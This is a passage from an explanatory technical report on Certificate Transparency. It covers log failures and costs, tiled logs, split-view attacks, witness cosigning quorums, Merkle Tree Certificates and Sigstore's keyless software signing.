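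Chrome retired the log on 21 July 2021. No website broke, because Chrome still counts SCTs that a log issued before its retirement, as long as they are accompanied by one from a working log. O'Brien told sites with SCTs embedded in their certificates that they didn't need to do anything, but CAs had to choose another log for new certificates.

Ayer counts seven logs that failed before Yeti 2022, also without affecting web users. If all the logs behind a certificate failed before it expired, its owner would have to replace it. Ayer considers this the least likely reason for an early replacement. CAs have sometimes had to revoke all their active certificates because of their own mistakes.

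### The stolen key that did not matter much

In May 2020 DigiCert found that intruders might have obtained the private key of another of its logs, CT2, through flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) says the company did not believe that anyone had misused the key. CT2 stopped accepting certificates on 3 May, and Google retired it on 19 May. DigiCert had planned to close the log on 1 May but postponed this after feedback from the industry.

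A thief with the key could have signed SCTs for certificates that were never in the log, with any date. Google still let CT2's older SCTs count, but, as the agwa.name post explains, a certificate also needed an SCT from a log in good standing at the time of the check. A forged certificate with a fake CT2 signature would still have needed a genuine SCT from a working log, and getting one would have made the certificate public. The SCTs from retired logs only showed that the CA had used spare logs in case one failed.

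### Twenty-three failures in ten years

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, presented at a conference in October 2025, Ayer counted 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log signed an SCT and never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
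| A checkpoint was inconsistent | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry was inconsistent | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody may have obtained the private key | 1 | 1 |

He then sorted the same failures by cause. "Asynchronous merging" means that a log accepts certificates first and adds them to its tree later.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Asynchronous merging | 6 |
| Unsuitable storage, mainly databases | 6 |
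| Unknown, probably asynchronous merging | 4 |
| Fragile configuration | 2 |
| Cosmic rays | 2 |
| Manual administration | 1 |
| Too few resources | 1 |
| Security compromise | 1 |

Ayer does not attribute any of the failures to a deliberate split view. But his list can only include failures that somebody noticed, and a log that showed a false list of certificates to a single victim might escape notice. He suspects an innocent cause for the four unexplained failures but has not established one.

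A split view would also produce inconsistent checkpoints. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log, so one key signed two different trees. An operator made a mistake during a recovery in 2017, and in 2020 another connected a test log to the live system and damaged two real logs. Outsiders could prove that the operator had signed contradictory checkpoints, but they could not tell from the checkpoints whether it had done so deliberately.

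### Promises that the log forgot

The most common fault arises because RFC 6962, the 2013 specification, lets a log sign an SCT before adding the certificate. If certificates arrive faster than the log can add them, it can miss the deadline, known as the maximum merge delay. This happened once in 2016, once in 2024 and three times in 2025.

Sometimes a log never adds a certificate it accepted. Ayer lists five such cases between 2017 and 2025, and a sixth in which a database was corrupted. Unlike a late entry, which eventually becomes public, an omitted certificate has a valid SCT but no monitor can find it in that log.

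DigiCert's logs failed in this way in March 2025. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, published the company's account of what happened to three logs, Nessie 2025 and the logs named Wyvern and Sphinx for the first half of that year:

- **3 March:** The logs begin to slow down, but the alarm thresholds are too high to prompt action.
- **17 March:** Google tells DigiCert that the logs are missing their deadlines. DigiCert's operations staff look into it the next day and report no major problem.
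- **19 March:** Somebody begins submitting final certificates in bulk. Submissions of that type rise threefold at Nessie, ninefold at Sphinx and twelvefold at Wyvern.
- **20 to 26 March:** Wyvern and Sphinx crash repeatedly, and staff restart them.
- **27 March:** Nessie's database errors become constant. Staff later find certificates in its database that are still missing from the tree after several days.
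- **31 March:** DigiCert agrees to retire all three.

Nessie's disks could handle 10,000 operations a second, but the log needed at least 20,000. DigiCert had sized the database from the previous year's volume, although the number of certificates was growing and their lifetimes were getting shorter. DigiCert blamed the slow response on too many alerts, gaps in training and unclear responsibility. The staff on duty did not know the log's software.

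Google staff were the outsiders who noticed the failures. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that continually checks whether logs are available, add certificates on time and stay consistent. Chrome also reported SCTs from the Wyvern and Sphinx logs for certificates that its auditing could not find in those logs. Devon O'Brien of the Chrome team advised operators to stop accepting certificates as soon as a log misbehaves, because a short outage does much less harm than a broken promise to log a certificate.

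DigiCert also worried about Yeti 2025, which used the same software as Nessie. It held 1.25 billion entries, more than the company had ever tested, and Nessie had failed at 880 million. Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team wanted to retire it on 1 July rather than immediately. Immediate retirement would have left DigiCert with no log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year, and a replacement takes about 100 days to reach browsers. On 9 July Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, announced that the log had "encountered unrecoverable errors". Chrome stopped accepting new SCTs from the log on 24 July, but existing certificates with embedded SCTs kept working.

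### Serving a log as files

An RFC 6962 log needs a server that computes responses. Anyone can request any range of entries, or an inclusion proof for any certificate, and the server looks up the data in a database. A cached proof for one certificate can't be reused for another.

In 2023 Filippo Valsorda proposed replacing these answers with files. The design became the Static CT API specification, and Valsorda wrote the first program for it, Sunlight. Google wrote another, TesseraCT, and Cloudflare wrote a third, Azul.

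*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes a tile as a file with 256 consecutive items from one level of the log's tree. Some tiles contain certificates and others contain hashes. The 256 hashes in a tile combine in pairs, over eight rounds, into a single hash, which becomes one item in a tile of the next layer. A tile in the bottom layer of hashes covers 256 entries, one in the second layer covers 65,536, and one in the third about 16.8 million. The levels in between need no files because a client can recompute them.

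Suppose that a client wants to check entry 70,000, counting from zero, in a log with exactly 16,777,216 entries. The SCT contains the entry's position, so the client can work out which files it needs:

1. It downloads the latest checkpoint and verifies the signature.
2. It divides 70,000 by 256, which gives 273 and a remainder of 112. It downloads hash tile 273 of the bottom layer and checks that item 112 is the certificate's hash.
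3. It combines the 256 hashes in that tile into one.
4. It divides 273 by 256, which gives 1 and a remainder of 17. The combined hash should therefore be item 17 in tile 1 of the second layer. The client checks this and combines that tile's hashes too.
5. The new result should be item 1 in tile 0 of the top layer. The client checks it and combines the last 256 hashes, which should give the root hash in the checkpoint.

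The three tiles total about 24 kilobytes, while an inclusion proof from an RFC 6962 server would be 768 bytes. The client also does the hashing itself, but the log's server only has to deliver files. A full tile never changes, so anyone can store a copy and pass it on, and the client will detect any alteration. Clients can check consistency from tiles too, by computing both the old root and the new one.

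The tile at the growing end of the log is usually partly full, and clients who fetch it early have to fetch it again. Adit Sachde, who was concerned about the cost of running a small log, estimated that these repeat fetches could double requests and add 50% to the bandwidth. In *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2024) announced that Google planned to give tiled logs ten seconds to add a certificate. After Sachde pointed out that monitors seldom check more than once a minute, the limit became 60 seconds.

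### Storing the entry before signing

Tiled logs largely remove the merge delay by adding the certificate before they answer. Valsorda (2025), in *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, describes a log that runs Sunlight and works through its submissions every second:

1. Certificates from CAs wait in a pool for up to a second.
2. The log gives each certificate in the pool a position, writes the tiles, and signs and stores a new checkpoint.
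3. Only then does it send each CA an SCT, which includes the position.

About 99% of submissions were answered within 1.04 seconds. An overloaded log answers slowly, which also slows down the CAs that are overloading it. If the disk fails during the second step, the CA receives no SCT and can turn to another log. Ayer recommends this order of work for every log because it is simpler and fails safely.

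Matthew McPherrin, who had helped to plan Sunlight, pointed out that a tiled log could still assign an entry a position, return the SCT and publish the tiles afterwards. DeBlasio confirmed that this is why Chrome allows tiled logs a delay of up to a minute. TesseraCT has a component that waits for publication, and Ayer advises operators not to switch it off.

Chromium's code ignores an SCT from a tiled log if the SCT does not include a position in the log. However, it accepts any number as the position and does not check that the log contains the entry, so browsers still depend on auditing to catch deliberate omissions.

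Ayer also recommends keeping the data in files instead of databases and writing software that tolerates configuration mistakes. Sunlight, for example, detects reused keys. He estimates that the three measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Merging and storage account for 12 in his table, and the unexplained and configuration failures bring the total to 18. None of the measures would have protected CT2's key.

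### What a log costs

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Aas, writing for Let's Encrypt, reported that its RFC 6962 logs had annual cloud costs "approaching seven figures", mainly because of their relational databases. Each half-year log took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and a test log had failed when it reached the database's 16-terabyte limit. Serving monitors required large machines with fast disks, and monitors that tried to read everything had overloaded the logs. Cloudflare describes databases of 5 to 10 terabytes that serve tens of millions of requests a day.

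Valsorda's log, Tuscolo, costs his company, Geomys, about $10,350 a year. It runs on one refurbished server that cost £5,250, and hosting and support cost £500 a month. When he announced it in May 2025, it was recording every certificate from Let's Encrypt. He was paying for it partly "to prove a point". He wanted a second server elsewhere in case the first failed. Let's Encrypt had run three Sunlight logs for a year, with one server handling each log's submissions. It thought its tiled logs might cost more than Valsorda's but far less than its old ones.

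MerkleMap, a certificate search company, disputes the comparison. In *Static Certificate Transparency*, it calculates that 20 terabytes of storage on Amazon's cloud costs $27,600 a year at list price. It puts the whole database at no more than $200,000 there and under $20,000 on rented or owned machines. It argues that the rest of the bill must be bandwidth charges, which Aas never mentions. MerkleMap says it keeps more than 18 billion certificates in one database for much less, and notes that Amazon is a major sponsor of Let's Encrypt.

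The objection partly misreads Aas, who blamed the cost on keeping the data in a database, including the machines that serve readers, and not on storage space alone. But he gave no breakdown, and MerkleMap is right that moving from a cloud service to one's own hardware would save money under either design. That must explain some of the gap between Let's Encrypt's bill and Valsorda's. *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency*, by another operator of an RFC 6962 log, supports Aas's main point, reporting that each request for entries requires a database query and fresh compression.

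MerkleMap's Pierre Barre thinks the protocol is not the problem. He announced in *CompactLog now supports both RFC 6962 and Static CT APIs* (2025) that his log program served both interfaces from the same tree, with no merge delay in either. This supports Ayer's view that a log can avoid merge delays under the old specification too. Barre then proposed an extension that would let RFC 6962 logs publish their entries in fixed pages. In his own test, reported in *RFC 6962 Pages Extension Specification Proposal* (2025), pages used 13% less bandwidth than tiles and about a quarter as many requests.

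Bas Westerbaan replied that an operator who finds the old interface too expensive will want to switch it off, while Barre's extension would keep it running. The extension's pages would make entries easy to store and copy, but not proofs. Tiles make both easy to store and copy, which is the strongest technical argument for changing the protocol. Westerbaan was answering Barre's proposal rather than MerkleMap's figures, and he wrote a month before Aas updated his closing dates.

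### Who may read, and who writes the rules

Logs that are cheap to run still have to limit heavy use. Tuscolo at first limited requests for partly filled tiles and requests from programs that gave no email address. Ayer objected that some logs were receiving only three certificates a second, so their tiles took more than a minute to fill, and monitors would hit the limit while looking for entries that should already be available. Valsorda dropped the limit on partly filled tiles but kept the one on programs without an email address, although Ayer believed it broke the rule against attaching conditions to reading a log. Barre feared that a dishonest operator could use the email addresses to show one monitor a different tree. Ben Cartwright-Cox, who hosts Tuscolo, answered that such an operator would use the monitor's network address instead.

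Barre also wanted the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to take over development of the specification from the small group that maintains it. Rob Stradling of Sectigo replied that the IETF's revision of RFC 6962 had taken years longer than planned and arrived too late for anyone to adopt. DeBlasio defended the small group's faster process but wanted more maintainers before Chrome treated both kinds of log alike.

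MerkleMap refuses to monitor logs that run Sunlight. It complains that the program accepts any 32 bytes as the seed for a log's key, so a damaged file full of zeros would produce a key that anyone could compute. By MerkleMap's account, Sunlight's author said this was not a vulnerability. The complaint may be valid even though MerkleMap has an interest in a rival program. But because of the refusal, MerkleMap's customers would not find a certificate recorded only in Sunlight logs unless somebody copied it to an older log.

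### A partial move to tiled logs

Chrome began accepting tiled logs with version 134 in March 2025. DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that each certificate would still need one SCT from an RFC 6962 log. The rule protected sites if the untested tiled-log software failed in several logs at once. It also gave monitors time to adapt and encouraged operators to keep running the older logs.

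By November, three operators had tiled logs on Chrome's list, and many large monitors could read them. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping the rule. He calculated that CAs could not safely rely on tiled logs alone before mid-March 2026, because old copies of Chrome take weeks to stop enforcing the rule. By June 2026, Google's published policy no longer included it.

Let's Encrypt planned to stop accepting certificates in its RFC 6962 logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. It had moved the dates back so that browsers would trust its new logs first. On 27 March 2026 it began to prefer tiled logs for its certificates, using its own and those of two small operators, Geomys and IPng.

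Other large CAs had barely moved by that spring. Valsorda, in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, counted the SCTs inside new certificates each day and found that only Let's Encrypt spread them evenly among the available logs:

| CA | Logs it mostly used |
|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | Various RFC 6962 logs |
| Sectigo | Google's and its own |
| GoDaddy | Google's, DigiCert's and Cloudflare's |
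| DigiCert | Google's and its own |

An AI model wrote the dashboard, and Valsorda said he had not read its code, so small differences in the counts should be given little weight. He asked the CAs whether they had run into problems with tiled logs. When Google first accepted tiled logs, it had not set a date for ending support for RFC 6962 logs, and it promised to accept new ones until at least the end of 2026. Monitors therefore have to read both kinds.

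## Split views, gossip and witness cosigning

Tiled logs prevent many accidents, but a dishonest operator can still sign checkpoints for two different lists. Certificate Transparency's designers expected users to expose this by comparing checkpoints, but that never happened at scale. For some logs, independent witnesses now compare checkpoints before anyone relies on them. Google plans to have Chrome require something similar for a new kind of certificate from 2027.

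### One log, two lists

Suppose an attacker controls both a CA and a log, or has stolen their keys, and wants to impersonate the bakery to one customer. The customer's software requires an inclusion proof with every certificate. The log has seven entries so far.

1. The CA signs a forged certificate for the bakery.
2. The log operator prepares two versions of the log with the same first seven entries. In the public version, entry 8 is a genuine certificate for some other site. In the private version, it is the forgery.
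3. The operator signs a checkpoint for each version. Both give the size as eight entries, but the root hashes differ.
4. The customer receives the forged certificate, the private checkpoint and the hashes h7, h56 and h1234. These lead to the root hash in that checkpoint, so the proof is valid.
5. The bakery's monitor downloads the public version, computes its root hash, finds that it matches the public checkpoint, and sees no forgery.

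Anyone who saw the log at seven entries can verify that either version extends it. Neither the customer nor the monitor can detect the fraud alone.

The operator then has to keep the two versions separate permanently. No consistency proof can link the private checkpoint to a later public one, so the customer's software could detect the fraud as soon as it checked the public log. Anyone who obtains both checkpoints can prove the fraud.

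Attacking a browser takes less effort than creating a split view, because browsers don't check proofs that certificates were logged. Two dishonest log operators can sign SCTs for a forged certificate and never log it. Split views threaten software that does check these proofs, and would threaten browsers if they started checking them.

### Why nobody ran gossip

Gossip, the exchange of checkpoints between users of a log, was the original answer. An IETF draft called *Gossiping in CT* described three methods:

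- A browser remembers the SCTs and certificates that a site has shown it, and hands them back to the same site on a later visit. The customer would eventually reach the real bakery, whose server would then receive evidence of the forgery.
- Browsers and auditors leave checkpoints at ordinary websites and pick up those that others have left.
- A browser sends what it has seen to an auditor that its user has chosen to trust.

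Privacy concerns shaped all three. Passing an SCT to anyone but the site it came from reveals that the user visited that site. Although a checkpoint describes the whole log, a log operator could sign a slightly different one for each visitor and recognise the browser when that checkpoint turned up again. The draft therefore limited how often a log could issue checkpoints and had browsers share only recent ones.

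The draft never became a standard, and no major browser adopted it. Few of the parties had a reason to take part. A site owner would have had to install software to collect reports that were almost always worthless, and browser makers would have taken on extra traffic and a privacy risk. Neither would have gained much until many others joined. Gossip also detects a forgery only after the victim has accepted it, and an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the exchange.

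### What Chrome's sampling can catch

Google had a browser and a copy of the logs, so it took on part of the auditing. According to Ristić, Chrome began auditing SCTs in March 2021. It takes a small random sample of the SCTs its users receive and checks whether Google has seen the matching entries in the logs. To keep Google from learning which site the user visited, the browser sends only the first part of a hash. Google returns every known hash that begins the same way, and the browser looks for its own among them. It reports the certificate only if the hash is missing.

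Sampling detects mass attacks more reliably than small ones. The forged Google certificate of 2011 reached at least 298,140 network addresses. If Chrome had checked one connection in 10,000, a single connection from each address would have led to about 30 checks. At the same rate, an attacker who intercepts 50 connections from one person would have a 99.5% chance of avoiding any check. That attacker may also be able to block the query, at least until the victim moves to another network.

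The audit also compares certificates only with Google's copy of the logs. If a log showed the forgery to Google and hid it from the bakery's monitor, the audit would find nothing wrong. It can therefore detect when a log omits certificates it promised to include, as DigiCert's logs did in 2025, but it cannot confirm that everyone sees the same list.

### From CoSi to today's witnesses

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposed making the comparison before anyone accepts a statement. In its protocol, CoSi, an authority such as a log operator publishes a list of witnesses, proposes a statement and leads a round of signing. The witnesses check the statement, and CoSi combines their signatures into one short signature. In tests of a prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses signed together in under two seconds. The design assumes that a list of witnesses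 stays valid for three years or more, as root certificates do, and that software updates deliver any changes to it.

Cosigning avoids gossip's main weaknesses. The evidence comes with the item, so a phone can check it offline without revealing what its user is doing. Cutting the victim off from the rest of the internet doesn't help an attacker, because the victim's software rejects any item with too few cosignatures.

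The witnesses now in operation use simpler specifications from C2SP, a project in which cryptography engineers maintain shared standards. Each witness signs separately and has to remember only one checkpoint per log. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* gives the example of a log, named "behind-the-sofa", that has grown from 20,852,014 entries to 20,852,163. Its new checkpoint takes this path:

1. The log operator signs the checkpoint, which gives the log's name, the new size and the new root hash.
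2. The operator sends it to the witness with the old size and a consistency proof between the two.
3. The witness runs the checks in the table below.
4. The witness stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one and only then returns its cosignature, which includes the time.
5. The operator collects cosignatures from other witnesses in the same way and attaches them to the checkpoint.
6. A relying party receives an entry with its inclusion proof and the cosigned checkpoint. It verifies the proof, the operator's signature and enough of the cosignatures.

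| What the witness checks | Its answer if the check fails |
|---|---|
| It has this log on its list | Error 404 |
| A key it trusts for this log signed the checkpoint | Error 403 |
| The old size is no larger than the new one | Error 400 |
| The old size is the size it last cosigned for this log | Error 409, with the size it has on record |
| The consistency proof is valid | Error 422 |
| If the size is unchanged, the root hash is too | Error 409 |

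The witness must check the size and store the checkpoint in a single step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the smaller checkpoint could replace the larger one, and the witness would no longer have a checkpoint covering the entries in between.

If the attacker submits the private checkpoint for the bakery's customer to a witness that has already signed the public one, the witness refuses to sign because the two checkpoints have the same size but different root hashes. It may also keep the rejected checkpoint as evidence, because the operator signed it. According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness that cosigns a checkpoint is stating that it is the largest consistent version of the log the witness has seen as of the stated time. A witness would therefore cosign a log full of forged entries, as long as entries were only ever added to it.

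A witness also doesn't need to read the entries, so an operator could obtain cosignatures and then refuse to show the entries to monitors. Monitors can still read them if the witness is a mirror, meaning that it also keeps a full public copy of the log. The specification lets a cosigner's signatures also state that it keeps such a copy, but clients have to learn separately which keys carry that statement.

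### How many witnesses are enough

No single witness can protect everyone, because an attacker who controls it can have it sign both versions of the log. A relying party therefore has a list of *N* witnesses and requires cosignatures from a quorum of at least *k* of them.

A split view works only if both versions of the log get a quorum. Two quorums of *k* members fill 2*k* places from only *N* witnesses, so at least 2*k* − *N* witnesses belong to both and have signed two contradictory checkpoints, which an honest witness never does. The attack therefore needs at least 2*k* − *N* dishonest witnesses, and the quorum rule prevents it when there are at most 2*k* − *N* − 1. The log can still get a quorum as long as no more than *N* − *k* witnesses are absent.

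| Rule | Witnesses that any two quorums share, at least | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Absent witnesses it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 of 15 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 of 15 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 of 15 | 15 | 14 | 0 |

Requiring signatures from a bare majority of witnesses protects against a dishonest log operator, but not if even one witness helps the operator. If two of three witnesses must sign, the operator can show a different version of the log to each honest witness while the corrupt one signs both, so each version gets two signatures. Raising the threshold fixes this, but the log can then tolerate fewer absent witnesses. Witnesses can also do harm by refusing to sign: if four of 15 refuse and 10 signatures are required, only one more witness can be absent.

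A higher threshold also makes each proof longer. C2SP recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Each signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older scheme that witnesses also use, so ten cosignatures take up about 24 kilobytes instead of 640 bytes.

The arithmetic holds only if all relying parties use the same policy. Suppose two apps rely on one log, and each requires cosignatures from two of its three witnesses, but the apps have no witnesses in common. The operator can show a different version of the log to each group of witnesses. The two apps then see different lists, even though every witness is honest and every user's proof is valid. Even if both apps use the same 15 witnesses, one that requires four cosignatures and another that requires ten may get them from entirely different witnesses.

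Monitors can compensate by collecting more cosignatures than relying parties need. If a relying party needs cosignatures from *k* of *N* witnesses and a monitor has them from *m*, the two share at least *k* + *m* − *N* witnesses. For an app that requires four of 15, a monitor would need 12 to be sure of sharing one. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves open how monitors would get the extra cosignatures. Some operators could fetch them in the background, but otherwise the witnesses might have to deal with monitors directly, which would add to their costs.

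*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes one way to keep policies the same. Sigsum is a log for signed checksums. Its users previously had to copy a policy, which lists logs and witnesses, from each program's release notes, and could end up with the wrong one. Sigsum's tools now include policies with fixed names and contents. The project will publish a new policy under a new name when new witnesses become available, so two policies may be in use at once.

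Software that requires several logs or witnesses must also check that they are different. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a Sigstore library that users could configure to require entries in several logs. The library counted entries without checking that they came from different logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw. A program that counted two signatures from one witness as two witnesses would have the same flaw.

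### The witness network in late 2026

The 10-of-15 rule assumes that the 15 witnesses could not all fail together. Google's TrustFabric team, which develops log software, has built a small dedicated device called the ArmoredWitness. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 of them. The hardware and software are open to inspection, and a log records the firmware. Spreading the devices out makes it harder to seize them all or coerce all their custodians. But TrustFabric operates the network and stakes its reputation on every device, so the 15 devices amount to one witness for a user worried about Google.

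Other witnesses exist, but most of their operators advise against depending on them:

| Operator | Witnesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TrustFabric | Development and staging | Production witness in preparation in April 2026 |
| Geomys | Staging | Runs the newest test version of its software, and no alarm wakes staff if it fails |
| IPng | Testing and staging | Production witness under construction in November 2026, with no launch date |
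| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis | One production witness each | In use for Sigsum |

The entries for TrustFabric and Geomys come from Transparency.dev and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*. IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, and promises support until December 2029. Rudberg points out that the three companies running Sigsum's production witnesses have the same parent. According to a poster from KTH, a Swedish university, Sigsum should withstand an attacker who controls the signer's key, the log and a few of the witnesses. But because the three companies are related, a user can't be sure that an attacker who controls one does not control the others.

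The network has made more progress in covering logs. Earlier witness software followed six kinds of log, including those for Go packages, Sigstore signatures and Android software, but adding a log meant updating every witness. Operators now share central lists through witness-network.org. Geomys reads the lists every 15 minutes, and Sigsum's tools for running a witness can now read them too. A new log can therefore reach many witnesses after a single request.

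Demand for cosignatures is still small. Sigsum's tools reject a proof that has too few cosignatures for the user's policy, but browsers do not require any for ordinary certificates. Sigstore could bring many more users to cosigning. In 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* said that the new version of its log would "soon" include witnessing. But by July 2026, Sigstore had decided to keep the old version as the default for the foreseeable future, because switching would disrupt existing software.

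### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browsers may start to check cosigned checkpoints because quantum-resistant signatures are much longer than the ones websites use today, which a large enough quantum computer could forge. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft standard at the IETF, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) calculate that a CA's signature and two SCTs would take 7,260 bytes with ML-DSA-44. The same three signatures can now fit into 192 bytes. According to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026), simply switching to the new signatures would push the opening exchange of a connection past 10 kilobytes and break about 5% of connections.

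The draft reverses the order of signing and logging. For the bakery, it works like this:

1. The CA checks that the bakery controls its domain.
2. The CA adds an entry to its own log, which contains only what that CA has issued.
3. The CA signs the state of the log. This one signature certifies every entry, so the CA no longer signs certificates one by one.
4. Mirrors and other cosigners verify that the log has only grown, and add their cosignatures.
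5. The bakery downloads its certificate, which consists of the details in the entry, an inclusion proof and the cosignatures.
6. A customer's browser follows the inclusion proof to a root hash and checks the cosignatures on it.

Unlike an SCT, this certificate proves that the entry is in the CA's log. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) goes further and calls it impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. The proof shows that the entry is in a tree, but whether that tree is public depends on the mirrors, because a dishonest CA could still prepare and sign a private version of its log.

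Chrome's rule for testing requires two cosignatures, one from the CA and one from a mirror that Chrome recognises (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). Two mirrors could each honestly cosign a different version of the same log, so this is not a quorum in the sense above. But each mirror publishes what it signs, so a monitor that reads every mirror would find a forged certificate in either version, and Google plans to check that the mirrors agree. To hide a certificate completely, a CA would need the help of one dishonest mirror. That is no better than the current rule, under which a CA that runs a log needs the help of one other log operator.

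Google also considered requiring two outside mirrors, one outside mirror, or a cosignature from Google itself, according to DeBlasio's talk *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), which has the same title as the draft. The last option would give the smallest certificates, but it would leave no independent mirrors and make Google the only check on the CAs.

The design should make the logs much easier to read. Each entry contains a hash of the site's key instead of the key itself, and no signatures. Each certificate appears once, in one log, whereas monitors now download several copies. DeBlasio estimated that entries would be one-eleventh the size of today's and one-hundredth the size of quantum-resistant entries in the current format. Operators can also delete entries that expired long ago.

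A second form of the certificate contains no signatures. The browser maker regularly fetches certain states of each log, called landmarks, checks them and sends their hashes to its browsers in advance. A site then needs only an inclusion proof that leads to a landmark. A new certificate can't use this form until the next landmark, and a browser that has missed updates needs the longer form with cosignatures. With the signatureless form, the browser relies entirely on its maker to have checked the log. Users already trust that company to write the browser, but a split view would be as easy to arrange as sending one victim a special update.

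### The trial and the timetable

Google and Cloudflare have tested only the landmark form with real users. Cloudflare was not a publicly trusted CA, so an ordinary certificate backed each new one. The signatures were of the type used today. *MTC experiment early results* (Valenta, March 2026) covers 1,000 domains and half of the users of recent test versions of Chrome. The median time to open a secure connection fell from 116 to 105 milliseconds, and the 90th percentile fell from 380 to 348. The longest proof was 512 bytes, and Valenta expected 700 to 800 if the whole web took part. Most browsers received new landmarks within two to three hours, and between 0.5% and 1.5% were out of date at any time.

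These results show that landmarks are fast and that browsers can keep up with them. They provide no evidence about cosigning, because the trial had no outside witnesses or mirrors. Google planned to test cosigning next. Clements announced in May 2026 that CAs and log operators in Chrome's programs could apply from July to take part, and that every participant would have to run a mirror for the others. Mirrors would have to be available at least 99% of the time over 30 days, and most of their checkpoints could be only a few minutes behind the CA's log.

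Google plans to admit the first public CAs of this kind in the first quarter of 2027. It will choose them from operators that already had a usable log in Chrome before February 2026, and open the programme to others in the third quarter. Let's Encrypt chose the same design in June 2026. The specification was still a draft when Benjamin and colleagues revised it on 24 May.

Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced the company's own certificate authority in September. Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026) reports that Cloudflare has applied to four root programs. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue certificates by the end of March 2027. About 73% of human connections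 to Cloudflare's network already use quantum-resistant methods to agree on encryption keys, but still rely on the older kind of certificate to identify the website.

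## Sigstore and the logging of software and model signatures

Sigstore is a free public service that lets developers sign software without keeping a signing key. It records the signatures in a transparency log called Rekor. In May 2026 attackers hijacked a popular project's build system and published malware with valid Sigstore signatures. Outsiders found the malware within about half an hour by examining the packages, without using the log.

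### The trouble with long-lived keys

A developer who signs software with an older tool such as PGP creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, often for years. Anyone who steals it can sign malware in the developer's name, as the thief did with PhoneCo's key, until users learn to reject it. Users also have to find the right public key and work out from other sources whose it is, because a signature ties a file to a key but not to a person. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires a PGP signature on every file. But *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a comparison of five package registries, found that the Maven Central data it examined had no record of who had uploaded a release.

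Kalu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), 13 of whom worked for organisations that used Sigstore. Eight praised its ease of use, and several liked not having to create, distribute and search for keys. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, so the group probably included more Sigstore users than a random sample would have.

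### One signature, from login to verification

Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. Suppose that a project uses GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code by following a file of instructions called a workflow. A signature then takes these steps:

1. The workflow starts, and GitHub gives it a token, which is a short signed statement of which repository and workflow it belongs to. A person who signs by hand logs in with a GitHub or Google account instead.
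2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The program signs the package and discards the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.
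6. The project publishes the certificate, signature and proof with the package, in a file called a bundle.

The identity in the certificate looks like a web address. For undici, a package from the Node.js project, it consists of the repository nodejs/undici, the workflow file release.yml and the branch main.

To verify the package, a user specifies the expected identity and the login provider that should have confirmed it. The software checks that the certificate comes from Fulcio and contains that identity, that the signature matches the file, and that the inclusion proof leads to a checkpoint signed by Rekor. The certificate has usually expired by then, so the software also needs a trustworthy timestamp from the few minutes when the certificate was valid.

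Verifying a signature is useful only if the software also checks that the signer has the expected identity. Anyone with a Google account can obtain a certificate from Fulcio and an entry in Rekor, so software that accepts any valid signature will accept an attacker's. Like any CA, Fulcio could also issue a false certificate, so Sigstore logs the certificates Fulcio issues too.

| Question about a package | What a valid signature tells the verifier |
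|---|---|
| Has the file changed since somebody signed it? | No, it is the same file |
| Which account or workflow signed it? | The one in the certificate, provided that the login provider and Fulcio did their jobs |
| Did the account's owner mean to sign it? | Nothing |
| Which source code went into it? | Nothing, unless the signer added a statement about the build |
| Is the code safe to run? | Nothing |
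| Which registry supplied it? | Nothing |

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains the last row. If a project uploads the same signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical, so a user who meant to download the file from a company's private registry can't tell from the signature that it came from a public one.

Provenance, the statement mentioned in the fourth row, is a signed record of the repository, workflow and build machine that produced a package. Most users of npm, the JavaScript registry, encounter Sigstore in this form.

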